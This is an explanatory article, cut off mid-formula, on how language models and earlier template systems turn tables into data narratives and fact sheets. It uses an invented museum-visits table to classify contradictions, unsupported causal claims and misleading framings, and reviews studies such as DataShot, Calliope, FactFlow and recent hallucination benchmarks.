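# Misleading claims in data narratives written by language models, and how automatically generated fact sheets are checked

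## What a data narrative is and how a language model writes one

A data narrative is a text, often with charts, that tells readers what a set of data shows. Examples include a company's quarterly sales summary and the paragraph under a newspaper chart. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for everything from a sentence that sums up a few key figures to interactive charts with pages of explanation. The words matter a great deal even when there is a chart. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 98 publications on text in data visualization, cites a study in which more people took the main message from a chart's title than from the chart.

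Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many data narratives. Someone uploads a spreadsheet, asks for a summary and gets it almost immediately. The prose is fluent whether or not the data support it, so readers can't tell from the writing alone which sentences are sound. Someone has to check them, and what needs checking depends a good deal on how the text was produced.

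### Terms and an example

A fact sheet is a short document, usually one page, that combines several data facts with charts and a connecting story. A data fact is one finding computed from a table, such as a rank, a share or a trend. Both terms have been in use since at least 2019, when Wang, Sun and colleagues described in *DataShot* what they believed was the first system to make fact sheets automatically. To learn what designers include in fact sheets, the researchers divided 245 infographics from an awards collection into 793 pieces and sorted these into eleven types of fact. Plain values were the most common (24.5 percent), followed by proportions (15.0 percent) and differences (14.4 percent).

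The table below is invented, and it will serve as the example from here on. It gives visits to four museums, in thousands.

| Museum | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 400 | 250 | 300 |
| Abbey | 200 | 190 | 180 |
| Mill | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Tower | 50 | 48 | 46 |
| Total | 750 | 583 | 616 |

If a model writes a summary from this table, the table is the summary's source table, and a checker compares the summary with it. One data fact is a value: the Tower had 46,000 visits in 2024. Other data facts are Harbour's share of that year's visits (300 out of 616, or just under 49 percent) and the Abbey's decline in both years.

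A statement is one checkable assertion in the text, and a sentence often contains several. For example, "Visits fell in 2023 and partly recovered in 2024, when Harbour took almost half of them" contains at least three. A checker who marks the whole sentence right or wrong doesn't record which statement was wrong.

Some statements have exact truth conditions. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, studied sentences built on words like *all*, *some* and *most*, which express a relation between two sets. Write R for the things the sentence is about and S for the things that have the property in question. Then

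$$most(R, S) \iff |R \cap S| > \tfrac{1}{2}|R|$$

For "Most of the museums lost visitors in 2024", R is the set of four museums and S is the set of museums with fewer visits in 2024 than in 2023. Three of the four museums are in S, which is more than half, so the statement is true. "Visits recovered strongly" has no such formula, because someone would first have to decide what counts as "strongly".

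Fu and colleagues warn that tools built on language models can introduce inaccuracies, overstate certainty or leave out critical context. Those risks correspond fairly well to three ways in which a sentence about the museums can fail:

- It contradicts the table: "The Abbey drew more visitors in 2024 than in 2023."
- It claims more than the table shows: "Harbour's recovery in 2024 drew visitors away from the other three museums."
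- It is true but misleading: "Visits to the four museums rose by almost 6 percent in 2024."

### Three ways to get from a table to a sentence

Any system that turns a table into prose must choose which facts to report, compute them and put them into words. Template systems, direct generation by a language model and generation through code divide these tasks differently.

| | Template | Direct generation | Generation through code |
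|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of facts | A person, in advance | The model | The model |
| Calculation | A fixed program | The model, as it writes | A program that the model writes |
| Wording | A person, in advance | The model | The model |

#### Templates

A template is a sentence with blanks. For the museums, it might be "Visits to [museum] [rose/fell] by [change] percent in [year]", with a rule that selects "fell" when the change is negative. The program computes (180 − 190) / 190 for the Abbey and prints "Visits to the Abbey fell by 5.3 percent in 2024." The sentence includes a reason for the fall only if a person put one in the template.

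Newsrooms still publish text of this kind. The *Tampa Bay Times*, Florida's largest daily newspaper, runs what it calls an AI News Engine, built by the vendor United Robots. According to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, the newspaper's staff wrote every template, and the software fills the gaps with public records to produce short items on house sales and weather warnings. Editors read the house sale items before publication, but urgent weather alerts can go out without human review. One item gave the price of a home as $6.49 million, while the Creative Loafing article, which a person wrote, gives $6.9 million for the same house.

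*Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, calls rules and templates the most reliable option for text that has to stand alone, because they do not hallucinate (produce content that the input does not support). But the text they produce is stiff and limited in range. Vu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FactFlow*, a fact-sheet generator built on language models, quote "receipts_in_billions of France is 35.96" as an example of the older slot-filling approach. A template also covers only what its writer foresaw, so one that compares each year with the previous year will do so even when another comparison would tell readers more.

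*Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (Warczyński, Lango and Dušek, 2025) suggests that a template's reliability comes from the person who wrote and tested it. In the experiment, a language model, Llama 3 70B, wrote thousands of short Python routines, most of which fill a template from simple facts such as a person's birthplace. Once these rules existed, no model was needed to produce text, and the full test set took three seconds on an ordinary processor. Human judges read the output for 75 test cases and found major hallucinations in 13 percent of the rule-based texts, in 7 percent of those that Llama wrote directly, and in 33 percent of those from BART, an older and smaller model trained for the task. The gap between 13 and 7 percent is about ten texts against five, which is too small to rank the two methods, but templates written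 by a model clearly can contain false content. They are easy to repair, though, and a programmer fixed five faulty cases in about three minutes each.

#### Direct generation

A language model takes in one long sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts what comes next. A table has two dimensions, so software first has to flatten it, a step known as serialization. It can go row by row:

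```
Museum | 2022 | 2023 | 2024
Harbour | 400 | 250 | 300
Abbey | 200 | 190 | 180
```

or column by column:

```
2022: Harbour 400, Abbey 200, Mill 100, Tower 50
2023: Harbour 250, Abbey 190, Mill 95, Tower 48
```

*Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), a survey, describes text as the most common way of giving tables to models. It singles out Markdown, which resembles the first version above, as a text format that is readable and uses few tokens. Very large tables may not fit into the model's input.

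The layout affects what the model gets right. In the first version, "300" is close to "Harbour", but only its position in the line connects it to "2024" in the header, which may be thousands of tokens back in a table of five hundred rows. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (2026) tests the effect of layout by giving three models the same questions about the same 256-cell tables, in both layouts and five different shapes. Row-by-row text worked better for tall tables and column-by-column text for wide ones. The proposed explanation is that models recover a relation more reliably when its elements stay together in the sequence. Small changes in presentation can matter too. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025) cites 2024 work by Sui and colleagues in which leaving out the marks between parts of the input, or changing the order of the parts, lowered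 performance by up to 20 percent. Newer models may well be less sensitive to such changes.

The user's request, such as "Summarize this in three sentences", follows the flattened table. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. Suppose the text so far reads "Between 2022 and 2024, visits fell by". The correct continuation is 18 percent, since (616 − 750) / 750 is −0.179, but no separate step looks up the two totals and divides. The model has to assign "18" the highest probability, using the same process that produced "fell" and that will produce a reason for the fall if the sentence goes on to give one. Many current models first write out intermediate working, which makes correct arithmetic much more likely, but they generate that working in the same way.

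Eida and colleagues recount that older systems for turning data into text selected the content, planned the sentences and worded them in separate stages. A language model does all of this in one step, so an editor has no list of selected facts to inspect before the prose is written.

The result usually stays close to the table's vocabulary. A statement is grounded if it names only entities, columns and values that occur in the source table, and accurate if it is true of that table. For example, "The Abbey drew more visitors in 2024 than in 2023" is grounded but inaccurate. Almost all the statements from the four models that Eida and colleagues tested were grounded, but only about half of the smallest model's statements were accurate.

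#### Generation through code

The third method takes the arithmetic away from the model. Reiter (2023), a specialist in language generation, reported that everyone he had recently discussed it with, in universities and in companies, favored doing the analysis outside the model and handing over the finished insights. Today the model commonly writes the analysis program itself. Asked about Harbour's share of visits in 2024, it might produce this line of Python:

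```
share = visits.loc["Harbour", "2024"] / visits["2024"].sum()
```

An ordinary computer runs the line, and the software adds the result, 0.487, to the model's input. The model then writes "Harbour took 49 percent of all visits in 2024."

The division is now exact, but it may use the wrong numbers. If the uploaded spreadsheet includes the row of totals, as the museum table does, the sum of the column is 1,232 instead of 616, and the same line returns 0.244. The program runs without an error message, and the summary wrongly states that Harbour took about a quarter of all visits. The model also still writes the text, so the method doesn't prevent it from adding a cause or a forecast to a correctly computed number.

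Systems that work this way are now common. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 systems that use language models to automate parts of data analysis, from loading data and running code to drawing charts and compiling reports. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that turns a raw data file into an illustrated web article, splitting the work among seven roles played by language models. The Analyst role runs code on every column "rather than asking the model to estimate", and each finding carries a pointer to the script that produced it. An Editor role then decides which findings lead the article and which to cut, and drafts an outline of the prose. The Editor's choice of findings involves no calculation, but it shapes what readers will believe at least as much as the Analyst's work does.

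In everyday products, it is hard to tell whether a language model generated a number directly or used code to compute it. OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* says that the chatbot writes and runs Python for "some" data-analysis tasks, and it tells users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result. Someone who receives only the finished paragraph cannot tell which of its numbers a program computed.

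### Where such text appears

Many data narratives circulate inside companies. Power BI, Microsoft's software for business reports, includes a Copilot function that writes a narrative about a page of charts. Microsoft tells authors to check the narrative for accuracy and supplies footnotes that lead to the charts behind it. The narrative draws only on what the page displays, so if the page showed the museums' figures for only 2023 and 2024, it could not mention that 2022 was higher. Power BI also stores the author's prompt so that it can regenerate the narrative whenever somebody opens the report, so a colleague may see different wording from what the author approved.

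OpenAI's *Analyzing data with ChatGPT* (2026), a guide for office users, suggests asking for a ranked set of observations or a short executive summary to share with others. It recommends telling the chatbot not to treat correlations as causes, and verifying "a couple key numbers" before sharing the result, which would catch a wrong total only if it were among the numbers checked.

It is harder to say how much of this writing reaches the general public. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers, published in the summer of 2025, through a program that detects AI-generated text. It flagged 9.1 percent as partly or wholly machine-written. The study covers all kinds of articles and gives no separate rate for data narratives, but the rate was highest for weather, a subject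 made largely of numbers, at 27.7 percent. The researchers also read 100 of the flagged articles and found that five disclosed the use of AI.

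## How fact sheets are generated from a table

Even a small table yields far more data facts than fit on a page, so software that makes fact sheets has to choose a few, word them, chart them and arrange them. The first systems did all of this with fixed rules and templates. *DataMagic* (2026), a paper on a tool for making data videos, describes how more recent systems have used language models to produce both the narrative and the charts. The rule-based systems are now outdated, but each of their steps is explicit, and a later system built on a language model reuses their list of fact types.

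### Scoring and selecting facts

DataShot, the 2019 system, worked on tables with one row per observation. In that form, the museum table has twelve rows (four museums over three years, without the totals) and three columns: museum, year and visits. DataShot filtered and grouped the rows using columns of names or dates, and did calculations on columns of numbers.

The program went through subsets of the table, such as all rows, the 2024 rows or the Harbour rows. It combined at most three filters, because Wang and colleagues thought narrower subsets were usually uninteresting. It ran the calculations for the different fact types on each subset. For example, splitting the 2024 rows by museum gives ranks, shares and a maximum, while splitting the Harbour rows by year may give a trend.

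Each fact then received a score between 0 and 1:

$$score = 0.6 \cdot significance + 0.2 \cdot focus + 0.2 \cdot context$$

Significance measures how statistically striking the pattern is, so a steep rise or a large share scores high. Context is the fraction of the table's rows that the fact covers, and focus is the fraction that belongs to the group it highlights. The fact "Harbour accounts for 49 percent of all visits from 2022 to 2024" covers the whole table, so its context is 1. Harbour has three of the twelve rows, so its focus is 0.25. If the program rated its significance at 0.9, the score would be 0.54 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.79. The program always gave plain values a significance of zero, so "The Tower had 46,000 visits in 2024" would score below 0.1.

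To fill a page, DataShot grouped facts that shared a filter or a highlighted group, such as Harbour, into a topic. A topic's highest-scoring facts were often near-duplicates, so the program compared facts by type, measure and subject, took the best one and set aside the facts most similar to it for that round. A decision tree trained on the 793 infographic pieces chose the charts, and the sentences came from templates. DataShot placed the facts on the page as tiles in no particular order. This was defensible because just over half of the 245 infographics in the survey had parts that a designer could swap without making the page less clear.

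An ordinary program did the arithmetic and people wrote the templates, so a DataShot sentence was unlikely to contain a miscalculated number or an invented cause. But the program ignored what the columns meant, which could lead to errors. In the paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues discuss sheets they found unsatisfactory. One problem was that DataShot treated Shanghai and China as unrelated items. Similarly, DataShot would treat the totals row in the museum table as a fifth museum and rank it first every year.

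The choice of facts was the other weak point. One published sheet on shark attacks compares 305 fatal attacks on male swimmers with 25 on female swimmers, but the table doesn't record how many men and women went swimming, so the numbers don't show who ran the greater risk. The rule against near-duplicates may have made the choice worse in some cases. The rise in museum visits from 2023 to 2024 and the fall from 2022 to 2024 are both differences in total visits, and they share a year. A program that avoids similar facts could well print the rise and leave out the fall, which a reader would need to put the rise in perspective. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that scoring by rules of thumb might introduce bias.

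### Ordering facts into a story

A page of tiles presents facts without connecting them into a story. To add that connection, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Calliope*, studied how people move from one fact to the next. They labeled 2,583 pieces of 230 data videos and recorded how each piece related to the one before it. After a trend, for instance, the next piece offered a parallel fact 34.7 percent of the time, added detail 28.2 percent and presented an effect of the trend 7.1 percent. The other relations were a step forward in time, a contrast and a generalization.

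Calliope also measured importance differently from DataShot:

$$importance = S \cdot (-\log_2 P)$$

S is again statistical significance, from 0 to 1. P is the probability of arriving at the fact by choosing columns, filters and highlighted items at random. Highlighting one of four museums multiplies P by ¼, which adds two bits of information. This formula favors facts that are unlikely to be chosen at random, which tend to be narrow, whereas DataShot's favored facts that cover many rows.

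There are far too many possible sequences of facts to try them all. Calliope used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in game-playing programs, which explores the most promising branches of a tree and judges them by trial continuations. Each node in the tree is a fact, each link is a relation, and each path from the root is a possible story. For the root, the program generated facts of the types that often open data videos and took the most important one. It then repeated four steps:

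1. Selection: the program picks the fact with the highest reward so far, say the trend in total visits.
2. Expansion: it generates facts that could come next, in the proportions found in the videos. Adding the filter "Harbour" gives a more detailed fact, the trend at that museum.
3. Simulation: within a time limit, it extends the candidates by further facts to find out which of them leads to the best story.
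4. Back-propagation: it adds the best candidate to the tree and updates the rewards of the facts that lead to it.

The search stopped when the best path reached the length or the amount of information that the user had asked for. The reward of a path was

$$reward = (\gamma_1 D + \gamma_2 L + \gamma_3 C) \cdot H$$

where D is the variety of fact types, L is "logicality", C is the share of the data that the story covers and H is its information content. The user sets the weights γ, which add up to 1. Logicality is the average likelihood, in the labeled videos, of the relations that the story uses. So a story counts as logical if its transitions are common ones, whether or not the facts in this particular table bear them out.

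The ordering step could therefore introduce overreach, which means asserting a cause, a forecast or a degree of certainty that the source table cannot support. To follow a fact with a likely effect, Calliope moved from one numerical column to another that was "most likely caused by" the first, according to an automatic analysis of the data. If the museum table also had a column of ticket prices, the program might place a fact about falling visits right after one about rising prices. Inferring causes from recorded data alone requires assumptions that the table can't confirm, such as that no unrecorded event affected both columns. The caption templates contain no word like "because", but a reader who sees the two facts in a row may well assume that higher prices caused the fall in visits.

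The templates could also distort a fact without suggesting a cause. They could describe a trend only as "increasing" or "decreasing", and either word would hide part of what happened to total visits to the museums, which fell from 750,000 to 583,000 and then rose to 616,000.

To test how Calliope orders facts, Shi and colleagues shuffled the facts in twelve of its stories, asked 20 people to put them in a sensible order, and compared the results with Calliope's order. On a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), the average agreement was between 0.49 and 0.65 for the three datasets, against 0.015 for random orders. This is decent evidence that Calliope put facts in an order people find natural. The test didn't measure whether the order suggested anything false, and a sequence that hints at a cause can feel very natural. The researchers also interviewed four data journalists, three of whom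 found the captions too rigid. That criticism seems plausible, since the template for trends ends in "needs to pay attention".

### A chain of language-model workers

Vu and colleagues built FactFlow (2025) because the earlier systems wrote stilted sentences and ignored what the columns meant. They point out that such a system, given a table with each country's gross domestic product and tourism revenue, might add up the gross domestic products of different countries, which would give a correct but pointless sum. FactFlow uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in five roles, which the paper calls workers. Each worker is a prompt with a task, a persona, step-by-step instructions and reference material, and its output goes to the next worker.

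GPT-4 never receives the full table, partly because large tables exceed the model's input and partly to protect private data. It gets a description instead. For the museums, without the totals, this would look roughly as follows:

```
CREATE TABLE museums (museum TEXT, year INTEGER, visits INTEGER);
visits: min 46, 25% 80, median 140, 75% 212.5, max 400, mean 162.4
museum: 4 different values; most frequent: Harbour, Abbey, Mill, Tower
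sample row: Castle, 2023, 520
```

The first line is a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, that gives the name and type of each column. Column statistics follow, and then a few sample rows with altered contents. FactFlow replaces names with others of the same kind ("France" might become "Italy") and changes whole numbers while preserving their order. It replaces continuous values with random ones from the same range, so a pattern in the sample rows may not exist in the data.

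Errors can enter before any worker starts. The museum table gives visits in thousands, but this unit is noted outside the table and is missing from the description given to the model, so the model can misread 46,000 visits as 46.

The Fact Idea Composer proposes facts and ranks them by relevance and significance. Its reference material includes DataShot's eleven fact types and suggestions from three senior data scientists. It works from the description alone, before anyone has queried the data, so it may rank an idea highly because of a pattern that isn't there. Omissions are a more lasting problem, because the later workers only process the ideas on its list.

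The Data Extractor turns each idea into an SQL query, which then runs on the real data. The numbers are therefore exact answers to the query, though not necessarily to the question. Suppose the idea is to show how visits have changed since 2022, and the worker writes:

```
SELECT year, SUM(visits) FROM museums
WHERE year > 2022 GROUP BY year;
```

The query runs without errors and returns 583 for 2023 and 616 for 2024, but its condition should have been `year >= 2022`. Without 2022, the result shows a rise, while the full table shows a fall from 750 to 616. In FactFlow's validation step, the model receives the query and a description of its result, and is asked to "refine any syntactical errors". The step, as Vu and colleagues describe it, is meant to repair badly formed code. This query is well formed, though a capable model might still notice the missing year.

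Next, the Data Visualizer selects a chart type, the columns to plot and the labels. A fixed function draws the chart from the query result. This is safer than letting the model write drawing code, because the plotted values can't differ from the queried ones. The chart will still be wrong if the query is wrong, and the model can choose an unsuitable chart or a wrong label.

The Fact Writer produces the text and has the most freedom of the five. Besides describing the chart, it is instructed to generate questions about causes and, where the data do not suffice, to answer them from the model's general knowledge of subjects such as history and geography. The paper's example is "Why is France the most visited country for tourism?" Vu and colleagues argue that this background helps readers understand unfamiliar data, and for France it probably does, since economists and travel writers have covered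 the subject at length. For the museums, the corresponding question would be why Harbour lost 150,000 visitors in 2023. Neither the table nor the model's training data contains the answer, but the Fact Writer is still instructed to give one. An unsupported explanation therefore results from the instructions, whereas the other errors in this chain are accidents. Even if the explanation is right, the source table can't confirm it, and it appears in the same paragraph as numbers that came from a query.

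Finally, the Factsheet Organizer groups the facts into sections and orders them, and a fixed program balances the sections across two columns. The sentences no longer change at this stage, but headings and neighboring facts can still affect how readers interpret them. For example, one of the paper's sheets presents Beijing as a major innovation hub based on a table of failed startups.

The following table gives an example of what could go wrong with the museum data at each of these points.

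| Step | Possible result | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the table | "The Tower had 46 visits in 2024." | Contradicts the data |
| Proposing facts | The sheet reports the rise in 2024 and leaves out 2022. | True but misleading |
| Writing the query | "Visits have risen since 2022." | Contradicts the data |
| Choosing the chart | A pie chart includes the totals row as a slice, so Harbour seems to have a quarter of all visits. | Contradicts the data |
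| Writing the text | "Building works kept visitors away from Harbour in 2023." | Claims more than the data show |
| Ordering the sheet | The heading "A year of recovery" stands above three museums that lost visitors. | True but misleading |

### What the user study measured

Vu and colleagues tested FactFlow with 18 people, of whom six had no experience in data work, six had one to five years and six had more. Using a dataset on car sales (275 rows) and another on movies (198 rows), the researchers generated one fact sheet per dataset with each of FactFlow, Calliope and ChatGPT Plus. For ChatGPT Plus, which ran on GPT-4, they uploaded the file and asked for a fact sheet. Participants had five minutes for each of the six sheets and did not know which tool had made it. They rated content and visual design on eight criteria, from 1 to 5.

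Participants rated FactFlow's sheets 4.63 on average, compared with 2.84 for ChatGPT Plus's and 2.37 for Calliope's. All three groups of participants rated FactFlow highest, and its best scores were for being insightful and effective (4.78 each). With only two sheets per tool, it is hard to say how far the result generalizes.

The eight criteria did not include accuracy. The closest was "reasonableness", which a false but plausible claim can satisfy. Participants rated accuracy only in the second part of the study, after spending up to 20 minutes customizing a FactFlow sheet about the movies. They gave the result 4.39 out of 5 for accuracy, which the researchers defined as how well the facts reflect the dataset. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign that FactFlow queries and presents data robustly.

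The number can't support that conclusion because it reflects participants' overall impression of a sheet they had just edited themselves. Measuring accuracy against the table would mean listing every statement on a sheet, recomputing each one and reporting the share that were correct. The participants had not known the dataset before the study, and Vu and colleagues don't report that anyone recalculated a figure. A reader who hasn't added up the rows can't tell whether "Visits have risen since 2022" is true. Sheets with known errors would have shown whether participants notice them, but the study included none.

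Ratings of this kind may even favor claims that go beyond the data. Participants suggested that the text on Calliope's sheets could offer causal explanations for trends. A senior data scientist asked FactFlow to predict which movie genres studios would choose in the future, and the system struggled. Vu and colleagues cite such demanding requests to explain why groups differed in their ratings of alignment, or how well a sheet matched what the user wanted (3.83 on average). A system that made up a forecast might have pleased the data scientist more.

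### Checks on the finished text

Vu and colleagues describe no step in which FactFlow checks a finished sentence against the data. The validation happens before the Fact Writer produces any text. That text then goes to the Organizer and on to the user, who can edit it.

Some systems from 2026 do check finished text, but they produce other kinds of documents. *InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes infographics from written evidence, which the user supplies or the system retrieves. The system links each claim to the passage meant to support it. Once the page is complete, a fixed program compares the printed words and numbers with the intended ones, and a language model judges whether each passage supports its claim. The possible verdicts are pass, fail and unknown. The system then tries to repair what failed and rechecks the parts that depend on it.

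In a test with 200 requests, 28.5 percent of the finished infographics met every requirement on a separate checklist, up from 23.5 percent before repair. A single missing label was enough to fail a page, though, and only 0.57 percent of the factual claims lacked support or contradicted the evidence. A harder problem for fact sheets is that Li and colleagues check claims against passages rather than a source table. A checker can confirm that Harbour had 300,000 visitors by finding that number in a passage. But Harbour's share of 49 percent appears in no cell of the museum table, so a checker has to calculate it.

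*DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes reports from large databases. After the system drafts a section, a language model flags claims that the cited source does not adequately support. This check again relies on a model's reading of the source.

Lin and colleagues, whose system writes web articles, come closest to comparing claims with the table. One of the system's roles, the Inspector, links each sentence to the line of code or web page behind it, but the researchers note that such a link establishes traceability "rather than factual correctness". To test correctness, they had a model from another company rerun the scripts behind the computed claims on the original dataset and mark each claim as verified or not. They did this only to evaluate 18 finished articles, so a failed check would not have kept a sentence out. Rerunning a script can also repeat its mistake, as when a script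 counts the museums' totals row as a fifth museum and returns the same wrong share both times.

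## Statements that contradict the table

Since rerunning a script can't reveal every mistake, at some point a checker has to compare the sentence with the table itself. A statement can be grounded (it uses only what occurs in the table) without being accurate (true of the table), and the reverse is also possible, as four statements about the museums in 2024 show:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
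| Grounded | "The Tower had 46,000 visits." | "The Abbey had 190,000 visits." |
| Not grounded | "Harbour took 49 percent of all visits." | "Harbour took 60 percent of all visits." |

The Abbey's figure of 190 is wrong because it is the table's value for 2023. Harbour's share is correct, although 49 does not appear in the table. Shares, changes and averages are often the most useful things a summary can report, and most of them are ungrounded, meaning that they do not appear in the table. A program that only looked up names and numbers would reject them and accept the Abbey's figure.

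Changes over time show the same problem. Visits to Harbour rose from 250,000 in 2023 to 300,000 in 2024, a gain of 50,000 visits. In relative terms, the gain was

$$\frac{300 - 250}{250} = 0.20$$

or 20 percent. A summary with the sentence "Visits to Harbour rose by 50 percent" has confused a count with a percentage. Looking up the number wouldn't expose the mistake, since 50 happens to be the Tower's figure for 2022, while the correct number, 20, isn't in the table at all.

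### Kinds of error

The mistake about Harbour is one of unit. The table below adds examples of the other main classes.

| Class | False statement | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "The Mill had 98,000 visits in 2023." | It had 95,000. |
| Wrong entity | "The Mill had the fewest visits in 2024." | The Tower had the fewest. |
| Wrong direction | "Visits to the Abbey rose in 2024." | They fell from 190,000 to 180,000. |
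| Wrong unit | "Visits to Harbour rose by 50 percent in 2024." | They rose by 50,000, or 20 percent. |
| Wrong period | "Total visits fell by 18 percent in 2024." | They fell by 18 percent from 2022 to 2024. |
| Wrong count | "Two museums lost visitors in 2024." | Three did. |

The type of error can help a developer find its cause. For example, a wrong time period suggests a faulty filter, and a wrong unit suggests a missing label. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) noticed that language models supply a unit when the data don't include one. The unit is usually right for temperatures, but a wind speed of 10 could be in meters per second or kilometers per hour, so they added units to their data before running their experiments.

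The classes overlap, though. "Harbour had 400,000 visits in 2023" has either the wrong value or the wrong year, and nobody can tell which from the sentence alone. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, mostly avoided this problem by classifying errors by whether the incorrect text was a name, a number or some other word. They had tried categories based more on linguistics, but some annotators struggled to understand them.

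In one example, a machine-written report on a basketball game contains ten errors in four sentences. According to the report, the Memphis Grizzlies had a strong first half and outscored the Phoenix Suns 59 to 42. The Suns actually led 52 to 46, so both numbers are wrong, and so are the words "strong" and "out-scored". If an annotator corrected only the numbers, the sentence would still have the wrong team ahead.

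### Statements that the table leaves open

"Harbour was closed for repairs in early 2023" belongs to none of these classes. It may be true, but the museum table contains only visits. If T stands for the contents of the table and s for a statement, there are three possibilities:

- T implies s, so the statement is accurate.
- T implies that s is false, so the statement contradicts the table.
- T implies neither, so nobody can check the statement against the table.

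*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) similarly distinguishes "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the input, from "extrinsic" ones, which add to it. Reporting a team's record as 18 wins and 4 losses is an intrinsic hallucination if the data list 5 losses. Researchers have defined such categories differently, and *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) argues that the field was still unclear about them and proposes a scheme based on logic.

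A small change in wording can turn an accurate statement into one that can't be checked against the table. "Harbour was the most visited of the four museums in 2024" is accurate, but "Harbour was the city's most visited museum in 2024" may not be, because the city may have a fifth museum that isn't in the table.

Whether a statement counts as an error also depends on the evidence used to check it. Thomson and colleagues checked the basketball reports against the real world instead of the data the system received. Suppose the data record a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies but not its location. "The game took place in Memphis" is very likely true, although teams occasionally play home games elsewhere. The sentence is always an error under a strict comparison with the data, but when checked against the real world, it is an error only if the game took place somewhere else.

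The source table is often the only evidence available for checking a fact sheet, so "accurate" here means true of the table. This makes accuracy easier to check, but an accurate statement can still be false of the world. If a clerk typed 250 for Harbour's 2023 visits when the real number was 350, and the table correctly shows 300 for 2024, then "Visits to Harbour rose by 20 percent in 2024" is accurate even though visits fell.

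### How annotators mark errors

To measure error rates, researchers need annotators to mark errors in the same way. Kasner and Dušek asked theirs to mark the exact words at fault and assign each error to one of four categories. Their example is a short text about a Nokia phone. The phone's data list three colors (black, blue and grey) and a display of 320 by 240 pixels.

| Category | Meaning | Example from the text |
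|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Contradicts the data | The display has 320 by 320 pixels. |
| Not checkable | The data neither confirm nor rule it out | Nokia makes the phone in Finland. |
| Misleading | Gives a false impression in context | The phone is available in black. |
| Other | Irrelevant, repetitive or badly written | The data seem to be incomplete. |

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, used the same four categories. Their guidelines allow rounded values and do not treat omissions as errors. The second rule is sensible because a summary has to leave out most of the data, but annotators who follow it may well accept "Visits to the four museums rose by almost 6 percent in 2024", which is misleading because it omits 2022. The phone that is "available in black" presents the same problem. Counts of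 misleading spans are therefore much less reliable than counts of incorrect ones, and the three people who annotated texts for Song and colleagues hardly agreed on which spans were misleading.

### How often models contradict their data

Kasner and Dušek wanted data that the models couldn't have seen in training, so they collected new records from public sources between November 2023 and January 2024. Their test set has 500 inputs, 100 from each of five areas: weather forecasts, phone specifications, ice hockey results, health statistics over time, and general facts from the public database Wikidata. Three small, freely available models (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each wrote a paragraph about every input. The researchers instructed the models to add nothing that wasn't in the data.

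One hundred paid online workers then marked errors in 20 texts each. They found at least one error of some kind in 76 to 86 percent of the texts from the three free models. GPT-4, used as a model judge (a language model asked to rate or mark errors in text), found errors in 89 to 94 percent. Each of the three models averaged more than two incorrect facts per text. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better, with at least one error in 60 to 75 percent of its texts.

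The workers spent a median of 47 minutes on all 20 texts, or a little over two minutes each. That isn't long for checking a five-day forecast, so they may have missed errors. The bigger limitation now is that these models are far weaker than the ones people use today.

Song and colleagues ran newer models on the same test set, with GPT-5.1 as the main judge. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which received no special training for the task, look very different from those of 2024:

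| Subject | Incorrect facts per text | Texts with an incorrect fact | Texts with any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 0.00 | 0% | 11% |
| Ice hockey | 0.01 | 1% | 26% |
| Phones | 0.01 | 1% | 57% |
| Health statistics | 0.21 | 21% | 38% |
| Weather | 0.34 | 29% | 49% |

On average across the five subjects, about one text in ten contradicted its data. Nearly all of these contradictions were in the weather forecasts and health statistics, where a writer has to condense a long series of numbers into a few sentences. Texts about phones and hockey games mostly repeat single values from the input, and GPT-4.1 almost never got those wrong.

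The figures for GPT-4.1 may be too favorable. Its only judge was GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, and Kasner and Dušek had excluded GPT-4 from their own test because models tend to favor their own output. GPT-5.1 may also be lenient in general. When it and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both checked the texts written by Qwen3-32B, a freely available model, GPT-5.1 found 0.50 incorrect facts per text and Gemini found 0.85.

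*ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) includes the most recent models but tests a different task. Seven models described 896 charts from scientific papers in at least 150 words each, working from a picture of the chart without the table behind it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged what share of the findings in each description was correct. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 95 percent, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 87 percent, and Llama 4 Scout came last with 73 percent. In a trial on 16 descriptions, this method caught 88 percent of the errors, so the true shares of correct findings could be a bit lower.

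Many of the mistakes came from misreading the picture, such as mixing up which color stood for which category or misjudging the height of a bar with no number on it. The researchers also deliberately chose complex charts. A model that writes from a simple table has neither problem, so it should contradict its data less often than these scores suggest. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer errors on both tasks.

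### From one statement to a whole document

The ChartFI score is a share of statements, whereas Kasner and Dušek's main figure is a share of texts with at least one error. The same text can look good on the first measure and bad on the second. Suppose a fact sheet contains n statements, each statement is right with probability p, and the errors are independent of one another. Then

$$P(\text{all statements right}) = p^n$$

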